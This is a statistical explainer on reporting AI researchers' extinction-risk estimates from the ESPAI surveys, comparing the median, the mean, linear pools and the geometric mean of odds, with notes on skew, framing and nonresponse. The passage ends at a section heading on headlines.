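# Median versus mean in reporting AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk

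## What the surveys asked and how the answers were spread

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring questionnaire about the future of artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research organisation, sends it to researchers who have recently published in leading AI journals or conference proceedings. Many of its questions are about when machines will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. A few are about how likely advanced AI is to lead to human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome.

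Thousands of people have answered those few questions, and writers usually summarize the answers with one number, either the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so half the respondents are at or below it and half at or above it. The mean is the ordinary average, the sum of all the answers divided by their number. In 2023 the median was 5% on three of the four versions of the question and 10% on the fourth, while the means ran from 9% to 19%. Two writers can therefore report the same survey correctly and give figures that differ by a factor of two or three.

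### Who took part

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four waves of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most of the figures people quote come from the 2022 and 2023 waves.

The 2022 wave ran from 12 June to 3 August and had 738 respondents. AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, because it was sharing the email addresses with another survey team. The 2023 wave ran from 5 to 24 October. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found addresses for 20,066 people, offered $50 for taking part, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. There were 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those it contacted.

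The two years still seem broadly comparable despite the wider pool, because the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very close to those of the full sample.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues released the 2023 results in January 2024 as a preprint titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, with the same title, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025 and covers both the 2022 and 2023 waves.

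### The four questions

Everyone received the five-outcome question, which asks respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI is the survey's term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then say how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity will be by dividing 100% among five outcomes: "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", mildly good, neutral, mildly bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The number that people quote is the percentage a respondent gave to "extremely bad".

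That box mentions extinction only as an example, so a respondent could have had something milder in mind. To check, AI Impacts added two more pointed questions in 2022 and a third in 2023. These direct extinction questions all ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and they differ in the cause or the time limit:

- The general question asks about "future AI advances" as the cause.
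- The loss-of-control question asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year question repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years". It was new in 2023.

None of the three questions asks respondents to assume HLMI. Respondents could enter any number instead of dividing 100% among several boxes, and each saw at most one of the questions. In 2023, AI Impacts assigned the questions at random near the end of the questionnaire. About half of the sample got the general question, and about a quarter got each of the others. In 2022 the groups were far smaller, and only 311 people answered a direct question.

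AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains that the phrase about disempowerment was included to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people are still alive. The answers therefore don't show how much of the probability given is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster in their written comments, and AI Impacts concedes that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading shorthand for what they meant.

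### The results

The table gives the results for each question and year. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the mean. The interquartile range is the width, in percentage points, of the middle half of the answers. Grace and colleagues give both measures only for the direct questions.

| Question | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
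|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome, "extremely bad" box | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | – | – |
| Five-outcome, "extremely bad" box | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – | – |
| AI advances in general | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 |
| AI advances in general | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 19 |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 29 |
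| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 |

In every row the mean is well above the median, even where the median itself is 10%. (The loss-of-control row has the highest numbers in both years, although a narrower cause should not be likelier than a broader one.)

The last two columns indicate how the answers were distributed. For the general question in 2023, the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points. Its lower edge must be between zero and the median of 5%, so its upper edge must be between 19% and 24%. The middle half therefore extends at most 5 points below the median and at least 14 points above it, and a quarter of the respondents gave an answer of roughly 20% or more. The standard deviation, at 23 points, is also larger than the mean. Since no answer can be less than zero, that much spread has to come from high answers.

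The 2022 figures for the direct questions are somewhat imprecise. With 149 respondents and a standard deviation of 22 points, the mean has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the rise from 15.7% to 16.2% a year later could easily be due to chance.

### Every answer in one chart

Averages hide individual answers, but *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) charts all of them for the five-outcome question in the 2022 survey. Each thin column represents one respondent, with five colours showing the probabilities that person gave to the five outcomes. Black represents "extremely bad", and the columns are sorted by how much black they contain.

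In this chart, the median is the height of the black part in the middle column, 5%, and the mean is the black share of the total area, 14%. The other four areas, from best outcome to worst, are 24%, 26%, 18% and 17%. On average, the respondents therefore put about half of their probability on good outcomes and 31% on bad ones.

Most of the columns have little black in them, but a block at one end represents people who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 50%. They made up 9% of respondents in 2022, up from 3% in 2016, which Grace identifies as the most notable change between the two waves. Because each of them answered 50% or more, together they contribute at least 4.5 percentage points to the mean of 14%, or about a third of it.

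Besides the block of very high answers, there was a broad middle, and nearly half of the 2022 respondents answered 10% or more. "Median 5%" means that the researcher in the middle when answers are ranked gave a catastrophe a 5% chance, and many others gave it more. The common misreading, that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe, matters because it hides this spread.

On the same question in 2023, the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median did not change. One in ten respondents still gave that outcome at least a 25% chance. There was no such fall on the general extinction question.

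High answers came from optimists as well as pessimists. In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About 64% of respondents gave both the best and worst outcome categories a probability above zero, so many were unsure whether AI would go very well or very badly.

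### Why skew separates the mean from the median

Answers like these are right-skewed, meaning most are low and a long tail of high ones pulls the mean above the median. People often loosely call them "heavy-tailed", though the term doesn't strictly apply because a probability cannot go above 100%.

An invented sample makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that eleven researchers give these answers, in per cent:

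0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50, 70

The median is the sixth of the eleven answers, 5%. The answers add up to 178.6, so the mean is 16.2%. Five of the eleven people answered 10% or more. The two highest answers add up to 120, so they account for about two thirds of the mean.

The mean is higher than the median because an answer can be at most 5 points below the median of 5% but up to 95 points above it. The four lowest answers fall short of 5% by a total of 16.4 points, and the five highest exceed it by a total of 140. The difference is 123.6 points, or 11.2 for each of the eleven people, which is the gap between the median and the mean.

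If the most worried person says 99% instead of 70%, the mean rises to 18.9%. If the four least worried people all say zero, the mean falls only to 15.9%. The median does not change in either case. Two researchers who put the risk at one in a thousand and one in a million disagree by a factor of a thousand, but replacing one answer with the other would barely change the mean and would not change the median.

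The question itself does not force answers into this shape. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put an adapted version of the general question to the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. Answers were spread on both sides of the middle, so the choice between median and mean made almost no difference. The audience was self-selected, so its answers can't be used to estimate what AI researchers think.

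### How old the answers are

The 2022 answers are more than four years old and come from before the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 answers are three years old. Neither set measures what AI researchers think at the end of 2026.

A newer wave exists, but its results seem not to have been published. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for more recent figures, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. The methods FAQ, which AI Impacts published after the journal article, still lists them as forthcoming. In March 2026 the Harvard paper used the 2023 wave as its benchmark. Its own numbers were much higher, and it gave the gap of more than two years, with the advances in AI over that time, as one possible reason.

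Other surveys of researchers have come out since, but they do not provide a replacement for the 5%. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* covers more than 4,000 researchers, a larger group than the ESPAI's, but it is based on an open question about what worries them most, so the answers have no median or mean. On 7 November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. It is unclear whether that survey also asked for a probability of extinction, and support for the policy can't be converted into one, because a researcher could favour it whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

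## The case for citing the median

Most people who quote the survey want to say what a typical AI researcher thinks, and the median suits that purpose. On the general extinction question in 2023, the middle respondent put the risk at 5%. The mean was 16%, but that isn't the typical researcher's estimate, because 53% of respondents answered below 10%.

"Typical" here means middle-ranking, though, not common. On the five-outcome question in 2023, 42% of respondents gave the worst outcome less than 5%, 38% gave it 10% or more, and only 20% answered from 5% up to just under 10%. The median respondent is also a different person for each outcome. Among academics, the medians for the five outcomes, from best to worst, were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. These add up to 75%, although each person's answers had to add up to 100%. So the 5% is a sound summary of the answers about the worst outcome, but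 the five medians together are not any one researcher's forecast.

### How the survey's authors report it

Grace and colleagues put the median first. Their journal article gives the median for the worst outcome, with the mean in brackets. For the direct extinction questions, the text gives only the medians and a chart shows the means. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) announced the 2022 results with the median of 5% and no mean, but it also gave the share of respondents who answered 10% or more and noted that another 25% answered zero.

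Grace and colleagues don't always favor the median, and they don't explain why they do when they do. The abstract of their journal article gives neither a median nor a mean for extinction, only the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more. A table in the preprint lists each mean before the median. When they combine forecasts of *when* AI will reach a milestone, they take the mean of the individual probability distributions. Their practice therefore supports citing the median first, with the mean beside it, but it doesn't show that medians are the right way to summarize expert opinion. They may have used medians partly because the earlier surveys they compare theirs with did too.

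### Extreme and careless answers

A better argument for the median is that a few bad answers can't change it much. Suppose 26 of the 1,321 people who answered the general question in 2023 meant to type 5 but typed 95. Correcting those slips would lower the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% and leave the median at 5%.

Some respondents to this survey answered carelessly. The questions about dates asked for the probability that AI would reach some milestone by each of several years. That probability can't fall in later years, yet 206 people in 2023, about 7% of those who took these questions, gave at least one set of answers in which it did. Grace and colleagues excluded those answers. On another question, about the causes of AI progress, they saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that some people had misunderstood. They could check much less on the extinction questions.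 They could exclude numbers below 0 or above 100, and found two, but if someone misread the question and gave a number in between, it would have been included in the average.

The median also gives respondents less reason to exaggerate. Earlier waves of the survey got a lot of publicity, so some of the people invited in 2023 knew that their answers might end up in headlines. Someone who believes the risk is 20% but writes 99% adds 0.06 percentage points to the mean of the general question, and a hundred such people would add 6 points. They would not move the median, because their true estimates were already above it. There is no evidence that anyone exaggerated in this way.

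The high answers are not necessarily mistakes. A respondent who has thought about the matter and sincerely believes the risk is 80% has the same influence on the median as one who says 11%. That is a merit if the figure is meant to describe the middle of the field, but much less obviously so if it is meant to estimate the risk.

### The same answer on every scale

People can express a probability in several ways. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, or a "1 in 20" chance. Converting from one form to another never changes who is in the middle, because a person with a higher probability also has higher odds and a smaller number after "1 in". The median researcher is therefore the same person on every scale. (With an even number of answers the median is halfway between the middle two, so the conversion can be slightly off unless those two are equal.)

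The mean has no such property. Take three people who answer 1%, 5% and 50%:

- The mean of the probabilities is 18.7%.
- The three odds, written as decimals, are about 0.01, 0.05 and 1. Their mean is 0.35, which converts back to a probability of 26%.
- In "1 in X" form the answers are 1 in 100, 1 in 20 and 1 in 2. The mean of X is about 41, which is a probability of 2.5%.

The median is 5% in all three cases. Someone who cites a mean has to defend the choice of scale as well as the averaging, and the "1 in X" scale cannot represent an answer of zero, which a quarter of respondents gave on the five-outcome question in 2022.

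### Round numbers and the jump from 5% to 10%

Supporters of the median can also point to its stability. It was 5% on the five-outcome question in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and in 2023 it was 5% on three of the four wordings, although their means differed widely. On the direct extinction questions, the median was 5% for both academics and people in industry. It was also 5% for respondents who took their first degrees in North America and for those who took them in Europe, but 10% for those who took them in Asia.

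Some of this stability is real agreement, but some of it comes from respondents' preference for round figures such as 5% and 10%. The median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts a good deal, and then double when a few more people answer 10%. The published 2022 results are good evidence of this preference. The median was 5%, and 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 10% or more. At most half of the answers can be above the median, so no more than about 2% of respondents can have chosen a figure between 5% and 10%, such as 6% or 7%.

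The table shows how close each median was to switching between the two round numbers. The last column is a rough calculation from the published shares.

| Question | Share at 10% or more | Median | Answers that would have to cross the 10% line to switch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome, 2023 | 38% | 5% | about 330 of 2,704 |
| 100-year, 2023 | 41% | 5% | about 60 of 655 |
| General, 2023 | 47% | 5% | about 40 of 1,321 |
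| Five-outcome, 2022 | 48% | 5% | about 12 of 559 |
| Loss of control, 2023 | 51% | 10% | about 10 of 661 |

The four medians of 5% are not equally robust. The 2023 median for the five-outcome question would still be 5% after a large change of opinion, whereas a dozen people could have doubled the 2022 figure by answering differently. About as few could have lowered the loss-of-control median of 10%.

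The loss-of-control question had a higher median than the general one, even though it asked about a narrower cause. Grace called this weird in 2022 and suggested that it might just be because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between answers of 5% and 10%.

That explains why a small difference in opinion looked like a doubling. It probably doesn't explain the difference itself, which appeared again in 2023 with much larger groups. The means that year differed by 3.2 points, more than twice the standard error of about 1.2, so chance is an unlikely cause. People often find a specific story more believable than the broader event that contains it, and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is a more specific story than "future AI advances". If that caused the difference, the mean, which rose by about a fifth, gives a fairer idea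 of the size of the effect than the median does.

The mean of the five-outcome answers fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, far more than sampling error would produce, but a writer who reported only the medians would have concluded that nothing had changed. This is a more serious problem for anyone relying on the median's stability.

A reasonable reply is that a coarse summary suits coarse answers. A researcher who writes 5% probably means something like "small, but not negligible" and would not defend it against 4% or 7%. Quoting a mean of 16.2% suggests a precision that no respondent intended. This is a good defence of the median as a rough description, but the share of respondents who answered 10% or more would have been a better choice for tracking changes from year to year.

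### When the question moves everyone

The median protects against errors made by a minority of respondents, but not if the form of the question shifts nearly everyone's answers in the same direction. One experiment suggests that this effect can be very large.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, surveyed 912 college graduates about dangers to humanity. Asked in the usual way, the graduates gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and 5% for extinction from any cause. In a follow-up, the researchers first showed respondents from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, most of them apparently low, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median was 1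 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

Since 2% is 1 in 50, the AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. Because these are medians, a few extreme answers can't explain the drop. The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, and it is unclear how much each contributed. The experiment also doesn't establish which figure is closer to what people believe. Examples with tiny probabilities may pull answers down, and a percentage scale may discourage people from going below 1%.

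Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might affect their own respondents, but think researchers may be less susceptible because of their knowledge of AI and quantitative training. This is plausible, but they did not test it by putting the extinction questions in the "1 in X" form. They did test framing on a different subject. When they asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible, the combined answer was 17 years away, compared with 34 when they named the years and asked for probabilities. Framing therefore affected the respondents despite their training, but by a factor of two, which is far smaller than 600,000.

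They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, although one might expect practice with rare events to lower their estimates. In the preprint, they took this to mean that such people were unlikely to give radically lower answers after seeing more examples. The journal version rightly omits that inference, since people may think a lot about a risk because it already worries them, as the authors say.

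The data behind this point are also questionable. An appendix reports that 71% of respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but then lists a median of 5% for those who had "thought more". These figures can't both be true of the same people. The direct extinction questions show a smaller difference in the same direction, with medians of 9% for those who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less.

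The median of 5% comes from asking researchers for a percentage. Nobody knows what they would say if asked for odds. Converting their existing answers to odds gives an equivalent median, but it doesn't show how they would have answered a question that asked for odds.

### Medians from other groups

The survey of college graduates accompanied a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022. The tournament's participants included experts and 88 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk generally.

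The closest ESPAI question is the 100-year one, which has a median of 5%. Answers to it should be somewhat higher because it also counts permanent disempowerment. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median, from 0.49% to 10%, includes the ESPAI figure. The superforecasters' interval, from 0.10% to 0.75%, is entirely below it.

Two findings from the tournament give some support to limiting the influence of very high answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized it, reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so high answers may partly reflect general pessimism rather than a judgement about AI. Participants who were best at predicting what others would say also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. But predicting other people's opinions well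 doesn't make someone right about extinction, and the tournament's results so far don't favour the group with lower estimates. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are now known, superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress.

The 2019 survey by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues is a closer comparison. They invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI waves, which surveyed authors from the same two conferences. Opinion might have dipped and recovered, but a change of wording is at least as likely an explanation. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the 2019 survey altered many questions, including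 the definition of HLMI, and that much of its data is not directly comparable. The 5% median has been fairly stable across the ESPAI's own wordings, but other reasonable wordings might not produce it.

A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. These leaders are likely to be more worried than AI researchers as a whole, so the result can't update the ESPAI's 5% median. As with the Harvard audience, the choice between median and mean matters less here than in the ESPAI. The leaders' mean was about 1.4 times their median, compared with 3.2 times on the general ESPAI question in 2023. The gaps were similar in percentage points, 9 and 11, but the ESPAI gap was much larger relative to its median.

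## The case for citing the mean, and other ways to pool the answers

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe needs an estimate of the risk. The median answer isn't automatically the right estimate, because the other researchers' answers are evidence too. The simplest way to combine all the answers into one probability is to take their mean, and a good argument supports doing so if the researchers disagree in a particular way.

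### The expected-loss argument

Suppose that n experts give the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, and that one of them is right, in the sense that everyone should adopt that expert's probability. Nobody knows which one it is, so each has a 1/n chance. To get the overall probability P of the event, multiply each answer by the chance that it is the right one and add up the results:

P = (1/n)p₁ + (1/n)p₂ + … + (1/n)pₙ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

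Statisticians call the mean of the researchers' probability estimates a linear pool. If that mean is P and the event would cause a loss of size L, the expected loss is P × L.

In the invented sample of eleven researchers, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, and choosing one over the other can change a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 units and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that costs 100. Someone who uses the median expects to lose 5 units without the safeguard and turns it down. But if each of the eleven is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is 16.2 units, so buying the safeguard saves 6.2 on average.

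The median is misleading here because it doesn't depend on how high the answers above it are. If the five highest answers in the sample were all 99% rather than all 6%, the mean would be 46.2% rather than 4.0% and the expected loss would be nearly twelve times as large, but the median would still be 5%.

Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) applies this reasoning to a case with two experts. One says 1%, the other says 10%, and there is no way to tell which to trust. The mean is 5.5%.

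A weighted linear pool, unlike the simple mean, gives more influence to experts who seem more reliable. Giving the five highest estimates in the sample half the weight of the others lowers the pooled figure from 16.2% to 11.3%, which is still more than twice the median.

Means also add up correctly. On the five-outcome question, each person's answers total 100%, so the five means do too, apart from rounding. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of 170 people conducted in 2012 and 2013. Its summary puts the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three, which is the sum of two means, 13% and 18%. Adding two medians would not generally give the median of the combined category.

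Even if the argument's assumption holds, the mean gives only the expected loss if nobody acts. The value of a policy depends on how much of the risk it would remove, and the survey didn't ask about that.

### How the survey pools its forecasts of dates

Grace and colleagues themselves use a linear pool for their best-known forecast, the date of HLMI. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to show the probability that person gave to HLMI being feasible by any given year. They then took the mean of the 1,714 curves. The pooled curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, and the paper's abstract gives these figures as the estimated chance of HLMI by those dates.

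The "50% by 2047" estimate for HLMI is a mean of individual probabilities, while the "5% chance of extinction" is a median, and little in the wording shows the difference. If the mean is used for HLMI, it is hard to see why the median should be used for extinction. The mean answer to the general extinction question is 16%.

This shows an inconsistency, but the researchers could fix it equally well by reporting medians for the dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. Earlier practice doesn't show which figure to change, since Müller and Bostrom did the reverse, reporting medians for dates and means for outcomes.

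They had a good reason to avoid the mean for dates. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people chose very distant years. A probability can't exceed 100%, so one extreme answer shifts a mean of probabilities much less.

### If the answers are noisy readings of one number

In the expected-loss argument, the answers are rival views, one of which is right. Alternatively, the evidence may support one particular probability, which each researcher reports with some error. The mean of the answers can then be a poor estimate of that probability.

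For small probabilities, it is natural to think of errors as multiplying or dividing the odds. Suppose the right answer is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. One researcher overstates the odds by a factor of ten and says 34.5%, and another understates them by the same factor and says 0.5%. The errors are equally large in terms of odds, but the mean is 17.5%, more than three times the right answer, because the first estimate is 29.5 percentage points too high and the second is only 4.5 points too low.

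The geometric mean of odds avoids this. To compute it, we convert each probability p to odds, p/(1−p), average the logarithms of the odds, and convert the result back to a probability. In the example, the two errors cancel and the answer is exactly 5%. For a yes-or-no question, this method is the same as what statisticians call a logarithmic pool. If errors in the log odds are symmetric, the median of a large group also recovers the right answer.

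Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021), a post about forecasts in general. One reason is that it was more accurate than the mean or the median in the two large comparisons Sevilla knew of. Those comparisons used questions whose answers became known, and nobody can score forecasts of extinction that way.

Another reason to use the geometric mean of odds is that the order of pooling and updating doesn't affect the result when experts agree on how much new evidence should change the odds. Suppose two experts say 1% and 50%, and they agree that a new finding should double the odds. The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether they pool their answers before or after doubling the odds, but the mean gives 40.6% if they pool first and 34.3% if they pool afterwards.

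This is a weaker objection to the mean than it seems. The finding was more likely if the event is going to happen, so the expert who said 50% had given the finding a higher probability than the other expert had. Someone who thinks one of the two is right should now give more weight to the expert who said 50%. With the weights adjusted this way, pooling after the update also gives 40.6%.

### What extreme answers do to each figure

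For the invented sample, the geometric mean of odds is 5.6%, close to the median. The table shows the effect of changing one of the eleven answers.

| Change to the sample | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 16.2% | 5.6% |
| Lowest answer becomes one in a million instead of 0.1% | 5% | 16.2% | 3.1% |
| Highest answer becomes 99% instead of 70% | 5% | 18.9% | 7.7% |
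| Lowest answer becomes exactly 0% | 5% | 16.2% | 0% |

The mean barely responds to changes among very low answers. This is a weakness if the person who answers one in a million knows something the others don't, but a strength if that person simply typed a very small number. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both very low and very high answers, and a single answer of zero makes the pooled estimate zero.

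This makes the geometric mean of odds awkward to use on the survey. On the five-outcome question in 2022, a quarter of respondents answered zero, so the geometric mean is zero whatever the others answered. An analyst could replace the zeros with a small number, but the result would depend on which number. Using one in a million instead of one in a thousand would lower the pooled odds by a factor of 5.6.

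AI Impacts suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and notes that this hardly affects the mean and does not affect the median. The difference would have a large effect on the geometric mean of odds.

The five-outcome question raises another problem for the geometric mean of odds, because the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose two people divide 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes, one answering 80, 19 and 1 and the other 10, 40 and 50. Pooling each outcome separately and converting the odds back to probabilities gives 40%, 28% and 9%, which add up to only 77%. The logarithmic pool for several outcomes makes the total 100%, but its result for the bad outcome depends on how the other outcomes are grouped. It gives 11% with all three outcomes and 9% if good and neutral are merged. The mean for the bad outcome is 25.5% either way.

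### Rival pictures or errors?

The choice between these methods depends mainly on why the researchers disagree. If they hold competing views of how the world works, one of which is correct, the mean is the right summary and the median can greatly understate the risk. If they are all estimating the same value with some error, the median or the geometric mean of odds is better, and the mean overstates a small risk.

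The survey's published statistics fit the second account surprisingly well. On the general question in 2023, the median was 5% and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points. Since respondents favour round numbers, that half probably ran from 1% to 20%. In terms of odds, each of these is about a factor of five from the median, so the answers look roughly symmetric on that scale. If the log odds followed a bell curve with this centre and width, the mean would be about 16% and the standard deviation about 23 points, almost exactly what Grace and colleagues report. (The curve would put just under 40% of answers at 10% or more, compared with 47% in the survey. People rounding up to 10% could explain the difference.)

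But real disagreement could produce the same distribution, so the statistics alone can't distinguish it from error. The evidence about the respondents points both ways. Only 10.3% had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and many of the others may have been guessing. On the other hand, the respondents disagreed about how advanced AI will behave, including whether some AI systems in 2043 will take actions to attain power, which is central to a prominent argument for extinction risk. People who disagree about that hold different views of the world, so averaging their log odds doesn't cancel an error.

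Sevilla makes an exception for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, and recommends the mean for those. A reader commenting on the post asked how to combine estimates of extinction risk that came from fitting different probability distributions to the same data. Sevilla saw the appeal of the median but thought the mean more appropriate, because the possibility of a very high risk dominated the uncertainty. Sevilla advised reporting both, though the reader still preferred the median. It is harder to say which method suits the survey, because a researcher who answers 5% may already have weighed several competing sets of assumptions.

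Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose the six lowest answers in the invented sample are noisy estimates based on one view of the risk, and the five highest are noisy estimates based on another. The geometric mean of odds is 1.2% for the first group and 29% for the second. Averaging these two figures, weighted by the number of people in each group, gives 13.8%, which is much closer to the mean of 16.2% than to the median of 5%. The division is arbitrary, but it shows that the mean can be nearly right even when much of the variation is noise, as long as there is also one large underlying disagreement.

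None of these methods corrects an error that everyone shares. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate in other contexts, but that depends on some predictions being too high and others too low. If the whole field is too worried or too relaxed, every pooled figure will be wrong in the same direction.

Sevilla also reports that the choice of weights seems to matter much more in practice than the pooling method, and that weighting forecasters by track record works well in at least some cases. AI researchers have no track record on human extinction that could be used to weight their estimates.

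### Sampling error

A minority of high answers contributes much of the mean, but with this many respondents the mean depends little on who happened to be in the sample. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. For the general question in 2023, that is 23/√1,321, or about 0.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 17.4%. The other two direct questions had about half as many respondents, and their standard errors are about 1 point.

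### Who took part

A small standard error does not rule out participation bias, which occurs when the people who answered differ from those who didn't. This bias is a much larger worry. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part.

The mean for everyone contacted depends heavily on the 85% who didn't answer. If their average answer to the general question were 5%, the overall mean would be 6.7% (0.15 × 16.2 + 0.85 × 5). If it were 10%, the overall mean would be 10.9%.

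Nonresponse could also bias the median. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. The median for everyone contacted would be below 5% if fewer than about 49% of the people who did not take part would have done the same, a gap of about nine percentage points between the two groups.

Grace and colleagues took several steps to limit the bias and look for signs of it:

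- **Payment.** They first offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered the money to everyone.
- **Dropouts.** About 95% of those who answered anything finished the survey. Another 492 people opened it and left without answering. AI Impacts explains that they could see only the first three pages, and that only the third mentioned extinction.
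- **Background.** They looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. People in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and researchers with 1,000 or more citations at 69% of it.

The background differences don't appear to have inflated the results much. Industry and academia had the same median, and 59% of the highly cited researchers gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. People who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so having too few respondents from Asia would make the overall figure too low. But comparing backgrounds can't detect differences of opinion about AI among people with the same job, region and citation count.

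People with a strong interest in AI risk might have been keener to take part, so the most relevant check is whether they raised the median. AI Impacts separately analyzed the respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median on the extinction questions was also 5%, so enthusiasts can't explain that figure.

This protects the median better than the mean. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 10.3% who had thought "a great deal" about the subject gave an average answer of 60%. The mean for everyone else would then be 11.2%, compared with 16.2% for all respondents. A published mean for the people who had thought little would be more useful here than another median.

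Some people may also have declined the survey because they dislike this kind of research. In the 2024 wave, AI Impacts asked people who had declined to explain why, and two of the twelve who replied said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research. An informal poll suggested that such motives might account for about 10% of non-respondents. If all of them had answered zero, and the other non-respondents were like the respondents, the mean would fall from 16.2% to 14.8% and the five-outcome median would stay at 5%.

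A response rate of 15% is not unusual. The researchers cite an analysis suggesting that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations can expect about 10%. But a typical response rate doesn't make the respondents representative. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought the rate did not seriously undermine the main conclusions, but added that anyone who believes non-response makes the survey worthless should not cite it at all. That reasoning would rule out citing the median as well as the mean.

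AI Impacts suggests a more direct test: paying some of the people invited much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the higher payment brought in many people who would otherwise have declined, and their answers were similar to the other respondents', there would be much less reason to worry about the 85% whose answers are missing.

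## How journalists, campaigners and critics use the figures

Someone writing a headline or a speech about extinction risk usually has room for one number, which tends to be one of four kinds:

- the median, as in "a 5% chance"
- the mean, which is often two or three times as high
- the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more, as in "half of AI researchers"
- a named person's own estimate, informally called their p(doom)

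### The median in headlines

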